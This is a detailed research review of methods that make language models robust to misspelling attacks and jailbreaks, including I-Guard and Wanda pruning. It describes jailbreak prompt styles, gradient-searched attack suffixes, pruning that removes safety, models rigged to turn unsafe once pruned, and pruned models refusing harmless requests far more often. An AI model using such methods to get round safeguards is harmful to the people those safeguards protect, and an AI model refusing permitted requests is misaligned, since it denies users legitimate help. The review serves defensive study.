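Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, removed weights before fine-tuning. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a smaller one that can reach about the same accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights. Researchers had previously looked for such subnetworks in BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that many classifiers are built on, but they considered only accuracy on unaltered inputs. The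 subnetworks they found were even easier to fool than the full model.

Zheng and colleagues gave each weight a mask value $m_i$, where 1 keeps the weight and 0 removes it, and searched for the mask that solves

$$\min_m\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta;\, m\odot\theta),y)\right] + \lambda R(m).$$

This is the objective of adversarial training, but the program adjusts the mask instead of the weights $\theta$. The term $R(m)$ estimates the share of weights kept, so a larger $\lambda$ removes more of them. A switch between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so mask values may lie in between during the search, though over 90% of them end up close to 0 or 1. Zheng and colleagues then removed the weights with the lowest mask scores, reset the rest to their pre-trained values and fine-tuned them in the ordinary way, without adversarial inputs.

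The table gives accuracy on unaltered text, then accuracy under attack by TextFooler, which swaps important words for synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training.

| Method | IMDB, film reviews | AG News, news topics | SST-2, film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.1 / 12.2 | 94.7 / 14.9 | 92.0 / 5.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.8 / 27.2 | 95.2 / 24.3 | 91.6 / 14.4 |
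| Random weights removed | 93.1 / 7.4 | 94.0 / 6.3 | 83.2 / 2.4 |
| Robust ticket | 93.8 / 55.6 | 94.9 / 28.5 | 90.9 / 26.7 |

Removing random weights made BERT easier to fool, so the gain depends on which weights are removed. The attack was also run anew against each model. The reported robustness is probably slightly too high, because Zheng and colleagues tried removing between 10 and 90% of the weights and reported whichever share gave the best result.

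They conclude that some pre-trained weights add nothing to accuracy and harm robustness. In one control, they put the missing connections back with random starting values and trained for longer. On SST-2, this full-sized model reached 27.5% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the ticket, so the harm there seems to have come from the pre-trained values rather than the connections. On IMDB, the same control reached only 18.6%.

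Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *ROSE*, kept every weight but froze some of them at each training step. Their first rule relies on dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units. They run the same text through the model twice with different units switched off, which gives two sets of answer probabilities, $P$ and $P'$. Each weight then gets the score

$$r_i = \left|\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\Big(D(P\,\Vert\,P') + D(P'\,\Vert\,P)\Big)\right|,$$

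where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A high score means that the weight strongly affects how far a small internal disturbance moves the answer. The training step updates only the weights with low scores, for example the lowest 60%. A second rule freezes weights whose current gradient is out of line with its recent average, and a combined version averages the two masks.

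Jiang and colleagues tested ROSE on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial sentences that its makers produced with 14 attack methods and then vetted. On RoBERTa-base, a model of about BERT's size, the combined version raised adversarial accuracy from 24.8% to 41.1%, averaged over four tasks, while clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.9%. FreeLB reached 37.1% adversarial accuracy and 89.6% clean accuracy. The combined version was sensitive to the weighting of its two rules. With equal weights, the average of clean and adversarial accuracy was 65.0%, but with a 30:70 split it was 58.4%, not far above the 57.0% of ordinary fine-tuning.

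ROSE was tested on a fixed set of sentences because attack programs often produce sentences whose correct label is no longer clear. The sentences in the set were not written to defeat ROSE, so its scores only measure robustness to transfer attacks.

### How I-Guard chooses what to retrain

ROSE freezes the weights that react most to a disturbance. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *I-GUARD*, went nearly the opposite way and retrained the weights that seemed to matter most when the model went wrong. They worked with two kinds of misspelling that are common on social media. Phonetic ones change how a word is spelt but roughly keep its sound, as in "neveeeeer", and LEET ones replace letters with similar-looking digits, as in "w4rming". The procedure for BERT has six steps:

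1. Fine-tune the model as usual. Then misspell each training text word by word, starting with the words that most affect the model's answer, until the answer is wrong or no words are left.
2. Collect 200 texts that the model classifies correctly in their original form and wrongly when misspelt.
3. Score every weight on the original texts and again on the misspelt ones.
4. Subtract each weight's original score from its misspelt score.
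5. Take the $t$ weights with the largest differences. Unfreeze every submodule that contains one of them and freeze the rest of the model.
6. Fine-tune the unfrozen submodules on the original and misspelt training texts together.

A variant called I-Guard-adv uses only misspelt texts in the last step.

Because of step 5, the selected weights never train alone. This may matter, since Subramanian and colleagues wrecked a model by training only its largest weights.

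Llama-3.2-1B has about a billion parameters, and scoring every weight would take too much computation, so Mamta and Cocarascu fine-tuned it through LoRA adapters and scored only the adapter weights. They had trained the adapters to predict the next token, which gives no direct error signal for a label. They therefore also trained a small linear classifier on the model's last layer, with everything else frozen, and used the classifier's loss to compute the scores.

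### Shapley values and the shortcut

The scores in step 3 approximate Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the model's $n$ weights and the winnings, $v(S)$, are the model's performance when only the weights in the set $S$ are present. The value of weight $p$ is

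$$\phi_p = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{p\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{p\}) - v(S)\big].$$

If the weights are added to an empty model one at a time, the value of $p$ is the change in performance when $p$ is added, averaged over every possible order. A weight that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable weights get the same value, and the values of all weights add up to the full model's performance (taking an empty model's performance as zero).

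Ghorbani and Zou (2020) had already used these values in *Neuron Shapley* to look for the parts of an image classifier that attacks exploit. They scored its 17,216 filters, the units that detect patterns in an image, by how much each contributed to the attacker's success minus the model's clean accuracy. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and clean accuracy from 74% to 67%. Attacks made on other architectures also became 37% less successful on average. But Ghorbani and Zou point out that an attacker who knew which filters were gone could still defeat the changed model. *Few-Shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, 2022) applied the same idea to backdoors, pruning under 1% of a model's neurons.

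Exact values require about $2^n$ evaluations of the model, which becomes infeasible beyond 15 to 20 units, according to *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020). Ghorbani and Zou estimated them by sampling random orders. Even that would take too long for 110 million separate weights, so Mamta and Cocarascu used a shortcut from Kang, Li and Li (2023), in *FaShapley*, a method for pruning networks while keeping their certified robustness:

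$$|v(S\cup\{p\}) - v(S)| \approx \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_p}\right|\,|w_p|.$$

The right-hand side is the SNIP score, weight times gradient. To recover some of the interaction between weights, I-Guard's program sets a random 25% of the weights to zero, computes the score for the rest, and repeats this ten times for each text with different random sets.

A small example shows what the masking recovers. Suppose a model's performance is $1-(1-a)(1-b) + 0.5c$, where the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal 1. Weights $a$ and $b$ are redundant, since either one alone is enough to add the full point, while $c$ adds half a point regardless of the other two.

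| Score | $a$ (and likewise $b$) | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight × gradient, full model | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight × gradient, averaged over 25% maskings | 0.19 | 0.375 |

With the full model, the gradient for $a$ is zero because $b$ makes $a$ redundant. Masking gives $a$ some credit in the rounds where $b$ is missing, but only half as much as $c$. True Shapley values give equal weight to small, medium and large sets, whereas I-Guard only uses models with three quarters of their weights. A network that has lost a quarter of its weights without retraining may also perform little better than chance, and its gradients would then be a poor guide to the intact network. Mamta and Cocarascu don't report how well the masked models worked.

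The shortcut also loses the sign of the Shapley value, which can be negative. Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative values from a model that guesses gender from faces, and its accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. With absolute values, a weight that pushes the model towards the wrong label can score the same as one that pushes it towards the right label. A high score therefore shows only that a weight was influential when the model made a mistake, not that it was responsible for the mistake.

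Subtracting the clean scores is supposed to correct for weights that matter on any text, but gradients grow with the model's error, so the two sets of scores can differ in scale. In a two-class model, the gradient for every weight is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right label. If $p$ is 0.9 on an original text and 0.2 on its misspelt copy, this factor alone makes the gradients on the copy eight times as large. A weight that plays the same part in both would score 8 on the copy and 1 on the original, and the difference of 7 would count against it. Masking probably narrows the gap by making the model less sure of the original text. Dividing each set of scores by its total before subtracting would correct the scale more directly, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

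It is also unclear how much the masking contributes. On Llama, zeroing 10, 25 or 50% of the adapter weights in each round led to accuracies of 39.4%, 40.5% and 40.6%, respectively, on LEET misspellings. Mamta and Cocarascu interpret this as evidence that the scores are stable, but it may also mean that the masking hardly matters. A run without masking, which would amount to plain SNIP, could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

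### Results for BERT

The main experiments used two datasets. For fact verification, the model reads a claim about climate change with a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or isn't enough to tell. For sentiment analysis, it labels Facebook posts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, as positive, negative or neutral. A third experiment used tweets containing hate speech or offensive language. The Hinglish and tweet experiments both used a multilingual version of BERT. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean text, then on misspelt text.

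| Test | BERT | Adversarial training | I-Guard-adv | I-Guard | Share retrained by I-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, phonetic | 71.61 / 51.21 | 71.44 / 75.17 | 60.58 / 73.87 | 69.27 / 69.79 | 21.79% |
| Facts, LEET | 71.61 / 49.91 | 71.61 / 76.90 | 59.80 / 73.43 | 72.13 / 74.82 | 26.11% |
| Hinglish, phonetic | 67.26 / 40.46 | 67.13 / 60.43 | 68.68 / 56.31 | 67.96 / 56.31 | 28.98% |
| Hinglish, LEET | 67.26 / 40.25 | 65.72 / 72.16 | 59.77 / 71.77 | 67.78 / 67.13 | 27.67% |
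| Tweets, phonetic | 90.31 / 71.62 | 89.45 / 90.77 | 67.73 / 90.17 | 90.20 / 90.82 | 7.20% |

I-Guard clearly helped, but the accuracies mostly don't support Mamta and Cocarascu's claim that it balances clean and adversarial performance better than adversarial training does. Adversarial training did better on misspelt text in four of the five tests, by 2 to 5 points, and the two methods tied on tweets. I-Guard did better on clean text in four tests, but by 2 points at most, and it did 2 points worse in the first test. If clean and misspelt text count equally, adversarial training did better in every test except the one on tweets.

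The claim has more support from F1, which penalises a model for neglecting the rarer labels. I-Guard had the higher F1 in all five tests on clean text, by 0.1 to 3.9 points, but the lower F1 in four of the five on misspelt text, by 1.4 to 6.4 points. It might therefore be a reasonable choice for a user who expects mostly clean text, but probably not for one who expects many attacks.

The adversarial training used for comparison was also fairly weak, because Mamta and Cocarascu made the misspelt texts once and did not search for new ones as the model changed.

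The paper presents the smaller share of retrained weights as a saving in computation but gives no training times. Scoring takes little computation, since 200 pairs of texts with ten maskings each come to 4,000 passes through the model, fewer than the 5,756 in one round of training on the fact-verification data. However, I-Guard needs a fully fine-tuned model to start from and, like adversarial training, misspelt copies of the training texts.

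### Results for Llama

On Llama-3.2-1B, I-Guard retrained 20 to 25 of 224 LoRA modules and did better than adversarial training of all of them.

| Test | Llama | Adversarial training of all adapters | I-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, phonetic | 57.20 / 15.00 | 43.23 / 31.93 | 58.77 / 39.09 |
| Facts, LEET | 57.20 / 18.76 | 51.11 / 31.93 | 56.27 / 40.13 |
| Hinglish, phonetic | 45.74 / 19.29 | 51.80 / 35.28 | 52.06 / 38.65 |
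| Hinglish, LEET | 45.74 / 22.55 | 50.23 / 39.94 | 49.87 / 40.46 |

This is the best evidence for I-Guard's selection, but the models were poor classifiers to begin with. Llama got 57% of the clean facts and 46% of the clean posts right, far below the much smaller BERT. After the defence, it still got at least 59% of misspelt texts wrong. The two results for adversarial training on misspelt facts are identical in both F1 and accuracy, although they come from models with different clean scores. This may be a copying error, and it affects the two comparisons where I-Guard's lead is largest.

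### How much the selection matters

Any retraining on misspelt text should help a classifier handle such text, so the crucial control is to retrain randomly chosen weights. Mamta and Cocarascu ran this control for BERT on Hinglish posts with LEET misspellings, and they also tried retraining only the last layer.

| Weights retrained | Original and misspelt data | Misspelt data only |
|---|---|---|
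| None | 67.26 / 40.25 | 67.26 / 40.25 |
| Random 30% | 67.55 / 62.98 | 44.58 / 74.80 |
| Last layer | 63.56 / 63.33 | 48.45 / 73.58 |
| Chosen by I-Guard | 67.78 / 67.13 | 59.77 / 71.77 |

Retraining randomly chosen parameters produced about 85% of I-Guard's gain on misspelt text and the same accuracy on clean text. The remaining 4.15 points amount to 32 of the 776 test posts. This difference could be real, but Mamta and Cocarascu report neither a margin of error nor more than one random draw. The choice of parameters mattered more when the training data contained only misspelt text. I-Guard's choice then preserved 15 points more accuracy on clean text than the random choice, but scored 3 points lower on misspelt text.

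How many weights get retrained depends on $t$ in an odd way. These are the results for fact verification:

| $t$ | Phonetic: share retrained | Phonetic: accuracy | LEET: share retrained | LEET: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.016% | 67.88 / 68.48 | 0.018% | 67.27 / 67.36 |
| 100 | 0.020% | 68.14 / 68.48 | 0.023% | 67.53 / 68.66 |
| 150 | 21.791% | 69.18 / 69.77 | 0.024% | 67.62 / 68.83 |
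| 200 | 21.793% | 69.35 / 69.79 | 26.105% | 72.13 / 74.82 |
| 250 | 21.794% | 69.27 / 69.79 | 26.106% | 72.04 / 73.78 |

The share jumps from about 0.02% to over 20% because a single selected weight unfreezes its whole submodule, and BERT's submodules vary greatly in size. At $t=50$, the unfrozen submodules make up 0.016% of the model, or about 17,500 weights. One of BERT's attention matrices has $768 \times 768$ weights, or about 590,000, so the top 50 weights must all be in smaller components, probably biases and the scaling factors of normalisation layers. Those scaling factors tend to be much larger than ordinary weights, and each affects one feature of every token, which would give them high scores under any method that multiplies weight by gradient.

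The size of the leap matches the embedding tables. The standard English BERT has 30,522 tokens and 512 positions with 768 numbers each, which makes 23.8 million weights, or 21.77% of the model. The phonetic share rises by 21.77 percentage points between $t=100$ and $t=150$. For LEET the rise is 26.08 points, which matches the same tables plus 4.7 million weights, the size of two feed-forward matrices. So on English text I-Guard was almost certainly retraining mainly the embeddings of words and word pieces. This makes sense as a defence against misspellings, since a misspelt word breaks up into unusual pieces. But training must then carry gradients down to the model's lowest layer, so freezing the other weights saves memory but not much computation. The multilingual BERT can't have followed the same pattern, because its embedding table is about half of the model.

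For phonetic misspellings, retraining only the 17,500 weights in small components gave 17.3 of the 18.6 points gained, so retraining the embeddings added little. On Hinglish posts with LEET misspellings, retraining a similarly small share of the weights, 0.021%, gave 64.17%, more than retraining a random 30% did. It isn't clear that choosing weights by their scores explains this result, because retraining a random set of biases and scaling factors might work as well, and no one tested that.

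The table also gives a rough idea of the noise. Raising $t$ from 200 to 250 on LEET adds about a thousand weights to 28.6 million, yet accuracy on misspelt text drops by a point. In the four main tests, Mamta and Cocarascu reported a value of $t$ that gave the best or joint-best accuracy on the misspelt test set, and they don't mention using validation data to choose it. The reported lead over random selection may therefore be somewhat too large.

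### Other misspellings and the fixed test set

A model retrained with I-Guard was also more accurate when characters were deleted, inserted or repeated at test time. On fact verification, accuracy rose from about 50% to between 66 and 69% for all three attacks. On Hinglish posts, it rose by 15 points for deletions, 13 for insertions and 8 for repetitions. These attacks are not very new, though, since the paper's phonetic examples already include "increse" (a deletion), "changee" (an insertion) and "cooooold" (a repetition). Mamta and Cocarascu did not test adversarial training on these attacks, so it's unknown whether I-Guard transfers any better than adversarial training.

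More importantly, the paper doesn't mention rebuilding the misspelt test set against the defended model, and its results suggest that this wasn't done. On LEET facts, adversarial training scored 76.90% on misspelt text and 71.61% on clean text. An attack program run against that model would have started from the 71.61% of texts that the model got right and looked for misspellings that made it fail, so accuracy should only have fallen.

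Mamta and Cocarascu give no reason why a model would do better on misspelt text than on clean text, but a similar effect occurred earlier in image classification. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a classifier on images altered by a one-step method that used the true label, and it became more accurate on altered images than on clean ones. This effect, which they called label leaking, occurred because the alterations were so regular that the model could learn to recognise the label from them. It disappeared when they used methods that didn't need the true label, although *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even with such methods.

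Something similar could have happened with I-Guard's misspellings. The attack stops as soon as the original model gives a wrong answer. In the paper's examples, misspelling a claim makes BERT switch from "supports" or "refutes" to "not enough information". A claim whose true label is "not enough information" would be hard to attack, so the program would continue until it had misspelt every word. A retrained model could learn that heavily misspelt claims usually have that label.

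The F1 scores fit this explanation. On LEET facts, undefended BERT had an accuracy of 49.91% and an F1 of 22.52%. If F1 is an average over the three labels, as is usual, this combination is possible only when nearly all the correct predictions have the same label. LEET posts in Hinglish show much the same pattern, and there too adversarial training scored higher on misspelt text than on clean text. On phonetic Hinglish, where the correct predictions had a greater mix of labels, it scored lower on misspelt text. These are only a handful of cases, and a direct check would be to measure how well the number of misspelt words alone predicts the label.

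A fixed adversarial test set can even make an undefended model look robust. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020), Si, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB reviews and attacked it with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to 3.48%. They then fine-tuned BERT twice more, changing only the random seed. The new models scored 76.64% and 76.23% on the adversarial reviews made for the first model, but 1.64% and 2.46% when Si and colleagues re-ran the attack against each of them. Later work such as *Robust Text Classification* (2023) tests classifiers both ways.

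LEET misspellings are cruder than TextFooler's synonyms, so changing the seed might help less against them. Training BERT further on clean text only, then testing it on the same misspelt texts, would settle this, but all the controls Mamta and Cocarascu report used misspelt training data.

It is also unclear how I-Guard would do against a fresh attack. The nearest evidence is from Si and colleagues, who tested the effect of adding adversarial texts to the training data by re-running TextFooler against each model. The added texts raised BERT's accuracy under attack on IMDB from 1.64% to only 3.07%, but raised RoBERTa's on AG News from 25.53% to 44.61%.

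## Pruning weights to resist jailbreaks: Hasan and colleagues, 2024

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) removed weights from chat models without retraining them, which takes much less computation than I-Guard. They chose the weights with Wanda, an ordinary compression method not designed for safety, whereas Zheng and colleagues used adversarial inputs. Removing up to 20% of LLaMA-2 Chat's attention weights made it refuse more jailbreaks, but removing 30% made it refuse fewer.

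### How Wanda chooses what to remove

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda. It gives the weight that connects input feature $j$ of a layer to output $i$ the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2.$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of feature $j$ over all the tokens in the calibration data, a sample text, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is exactly how much output $i$ would change over that sample, measured the same way, if the weight alone were set to zero. Wanda is fast because, unlike SNIP, it needs no gradients. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used it to prune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 41 seconds.

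Wanda then compares the weights that feed the same output and removes the lowest-scoring share, known as the sparsity. Suppose four weights feed one output:

| Weight | Size of its input, $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| −0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

At 25% sparsity, Wanda removes the largest weight, 0.9, because its input is usually close to zero. Pruning by size alone would remove the smallest weight, 0.1, even though it affects the output most.

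Wanda removes the least influential weights, whereas Dai and colleagues zeroed the most influential ones. Wanda is meant to change the model's behaviour as little as possible, so it is surprising that it affects jailbreaks at all.

### The experiment

Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, dangerous practices such as substance abuse, and unlawful behaviour. They put each task into ten jailbreak prompts, for a total of 2,250 prompts. Four of the ten rely on role-play, three on shifting the model's attention to another activity, and three on claiming special privileges.

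Hasan and colleagues tested three chat models with 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-2 Chat had the most safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 had no training of that kind. They pruned the attention layers of each model to 10, 20 and 30% sparsity. Attention weights make up about a third of LLaMA-2 Chat, so pruning them to 20% sparsity removed about 6% of the model's weights. Pruning the feed-forward layers, or all layers, improved safety less than pruning only the attention layers.

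A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the responses as refusals, incomplete answers or correct answers. In an incomplete answer, the tested model attempted the task but its response was irrelevant, inadequate or wrong. Incomplete and correct answers both counted as successful jailbreaks. The classifier's labels matched human labels on all 59 validation examples, but with so few examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

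LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across the five categories, and the model resisted jailbreaks best at 20% sparsity. If the 8.5% means percentage points, the model refused about 190 more of the 2,250 prompts. At 30% sparsity, the pruned model was easier to jailbreak than the original. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral hardly improved.

The standard benchmarks show little damage to LLaMA-2 Chat at 20% sparsity:

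| Benchmark | Unpruned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 48.32 | 48.10 | 47.49 | 47.04 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 78.55 | 78.18 | 77.91 | 76.87 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 19.71 | 17.82 | 18.20 | 15.47 |
| AltQA, finding facts in long texts | 52.19 | 52.63 | 51.97 | 48.68 |
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 6.94 | 7.02 | 7.16 | 7.26 |

Maths suffered most. At 30% sparsity, the model lost more than a fifth of its correct answers on GSM8K.

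Hasan and colleagues used the same ten jailbreak prompts before and after pruning, so the results don't show what an attacker who knew about the pruning could do. They tested only ten prompts with GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for an effective suffix.

### Why safer models gained more

Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning strengthens whatever safety training a model already has. A hypothetical example shows why the gain might depend on how often the model already refuses harmful requests. Suppose pruning makes a jailbreak prompt stop working in 10% of cases, and the model then treats the request as it would a plain one. Pruning would then turn 9.5% of all cases into refusals for a model that refuses 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 2% for a model that refuses 20% of them.

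This doesn't explain why the jailbreak becomes less effective after pruning, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. The models also differ in much more than their safety. Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because neither Vicuna nor Mistral had it and only Vicuna clearly became more resistant.

### Later tests

Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, tested Wanda on the same 2,250 prompts, with a newer version of Vicuna and a different judge. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, gave five pruned models 300 harmful requests without wrapping them in the ten jailbreak prompts. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer. For Li and colleagues' models, this is 100 minus the percentage of safe answers they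 report.

| Model | Requests | Unpruned | 20% sparsity | 50% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Jailbreaks | 30.4 | 28.0 | 24.8 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | Jailbreaks | 94.6 | 94.6 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 7.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain | 7.7 | 9.3 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Plain | 43.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Plain | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Plain | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

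Llama 2 again became safer and Vicuna, which was very easy to jailbreak, did not. But Llama 2's gain was only 2.4 points at 20% pruning, and it grew at 50%, far beyond the point where Hasan and colleagues saw it reverse. Removing the smallest weights worked almost as well as Wanda, with gains of 1.6 and 5.7 points, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on Wanda's score. Li and colleagues' judge only decided whether an answer was safe, so confused but harmless answers counted as safe, while Hasan and colleagues counted failed attempts to comply as jailbreaks.

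On plain requests, 20% sparsity changed almost nothing. The largest difference, for Qwen2.5, was five of the 300 requests. At 50%, all five models gave harmful answers more often. If pruning strengthened safety training in general, one would expect at least some improvement on plain requests, though three of the models had little room to improve.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, also found that 50% sparsity mostly left safety unchanged or made it worse. They attacked Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with suffixes computed in advance. The attack success rate on Llama 2 rose from 9% to 13% when they calibrated Wanda on harmful requests followed by refusals, and to 24% when they calibrated it on ordinary instructions. On Llama 3, it rose from 1% to 4% and 13%, respectively. The calibration data matter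 because Wanda uses them to estimate which inputs are small, and therefore which weights to remove.

Chhabra and Khalili also studied the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Both remained true after pruning, but the layer or token position where the direction worked best usually shifted. Quantization, which compresses a model by using fewer bits per weight, did not cause this shift. Chhabra and Khalili link the shift to the loss of safety, but their evidence is a correlation across a few compressed models.

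Other results for heavy pruning vary with the model. In *UniComp*, Llama 3.1 8B kept 100.7% of its original safety score after pruning with Wanda to 50% sparsity, but Qwen2.5 7B kept only 76.7%. The Llama result seems to conflict with Egashira and colleagues' finding that harmful answers more than doubled. One possible reason is that the *UniComp* score also gives models credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that refused less often overall would improve on that part of the score. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) had earlier found that pruning to 50% significantly reduced trustworthiness, while quantization to 4 bits did not.

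*Compressed but Compromised* reports that pruning 10 to 30% of weights made models more resistant to jailbreaks. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Hasan and colleagues' result: removing a small share of weights can help some well-aligned models refuse more jailbreaks from a fixed set. The gain may be only a few points, however, and heavy pruning often makes models less safe. None of these experiments shows that the gain would survive an attack designed against the pruned model.

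Pruning a model from an untrusted source is also risky. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare a model that seems safe until its user prunes it.

### Sharper attention or weaker comprehension

Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, in which a simpler model relies less on quirks of its training data and handles unusual inputs better. Their first piece of evidence is that attention heads spread their attention over fewer tokens after pruning. They also measured how much of the attention from tokens in the harmful task went to other tokens in the task rather than to the surrounding jailbreak text. This share peaked at 20% sparsity, as did resistance.

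The match is suggestive, but it rests on only four sparsity levels, including zero, and Hasan and colleagues didn't alter the attention directly to see whether refusals followed. It also isn't obvious that more attention to a harmful request should lead to a refusal, since it could equally help the model carry out the request.

The second piece of evidence is perplexity. Hasan and colleagues compared the original and pruned models on harmful tasks that both predicted equally well on their own. Once the tasks were inside jailbreak prompts, the pruned model predicted them less well than the original did. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to artificial text. But a model that understood elaborate prompts less well would probably show the same pattern, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

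In their third experiment, Hasan and colleagues used Wanda to remove 30% of the coefficients from linear regression models. This significantly reduced the error on new data in nine of twelve settings, but only by about 0.03 to 2%. The result shows that Wanda can act as a regulariser in a simple model, but it provides little evidence about refusals.

Alternatively, a pruned model might refuse because it has lost capability and can't keep track of the role-play or complicated instructions. The benchmark results in Hasan and colleagues' paper are evidence against this at 20% sparsity, but they are not conclusive, because standard tests can miss such a loss. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda, it kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. Its score for following instructions, which is closer to what a jailbreak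 prompt requires, fell by 27%.

Two other observations make capability loss a less likely explanation for the added resistance at low sparsity. First, a pruned LLaMA-2 Chat that misunderstood a prompt and gave a useless answer would have counted as jailbroken, so muddled answers can't account for the extra refusals. In one example from the paper, the pruned model adopts the name that the jailbreak prompt assigns to it and then refuses. Second, resistance fell at 30% sparsity, although capability loss alone should have made it keep rising. Both effects may still have occurred, with weaker comprehension helping at low sparsity and damage to the safety training outweighing it at higher sparsity.

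The case for capability loss is much stronger at high sparsity. Li and colleagues developed a pruning method for models that take images as well as text. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by a measure of how much more active its input becomes when a prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. As a control, they ran the same procedure with a general prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." They tested both versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on FigStep, which presents harmful requests as text inside images, and on TextVQA, which tests whether a model can read text in photographs.

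| Prompt used for pruning | Sparsity | Safe answers, FigStep | Accuracy, TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20% | 75.6 | 64.2 |
| Safety | 20% | 99.0 | 64.5 |
| General | 50% | 100.0 | 47.5 |
| Safety | 50% | 89.2 | 57.5 |

At 50% sparsity, the version pruned with the general prompt looked perfectly safe but was much worse at reading, and a model can't comply with a request in an image if it can't read it. Li and colleagues conclude that such gains at high sparsity are largely a side effect of lost capacity. At 20%, however, pruning with the safety prompt produced far more safe answers with no loss of reading accuracy, so capability loss can't explain that difference.

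Putting harmless requests into the same ten jailbreak prompts would directly test whether Hasan and colleagues' pruned models refuse more often because they understand the prompts less well. If a pruned model carried out these requests as well as the original did, weaker comprehension would be an unlikely cause of the extra refusals.

### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Wanda's calibration text need not relate to safety, so any effect on refusals is incidental. Pruning weights chosen for their role in safety has much larger effects, and can either weaken or strengthen it. Wei and colleagues identified about 3% of a model's parameters whose removal compromised safety while barely affecting the model's usefulness. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), Dashtbani and Dmitrienko try to make safety less dependent on so few parameters by gradually removing safety-critical neurons during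 fine-tuning, so that other parts of the model have to take over their function. The resulting models were substantially more robust to pruning attacks.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, did the reverse and removed about 3% of the weights that contributed most to harmful answers. They computed each weight's Wanda score on the tokens of the model's unsafe responses and again on those of its safe responses, then divided the first score by the second. A weight with a high ratio is much more active in unsafe responses. They removed 10% of the weights in one component at a time and recomputed the scores after each step.

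They applied this to Mistral Instruct v0.2, which had gained almost nothing in Hasan and colleagues' experiment. Unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, and the success rates of four automated jailbreak attacks fell from 46–54% to 1–22%. Removing 3% of weights uniformly in a single pass worked far worse, leaving 11.2% of answers unsafe and cutting the model's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70.

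*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports that pruning reduced harmful answers under several kinds of attack, including translated requests and prompts with many examples.

The pruned Mistral model predicted the text of harmful prompts about as well as the original, which suggests that pruning had not impaired its ability to process them. It gave a lower probability to the first token of a harmful answer and a higher one to typical phrases of refusal. But over-refusal doubled, from 22.7% to 46.0% of harmless requests, and the usefulness score fell to 7.13. Some of the added safety therefore came from refusing more often in general. Over-refusal rose less in a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 17.7% to 25.3%, while unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.3%.

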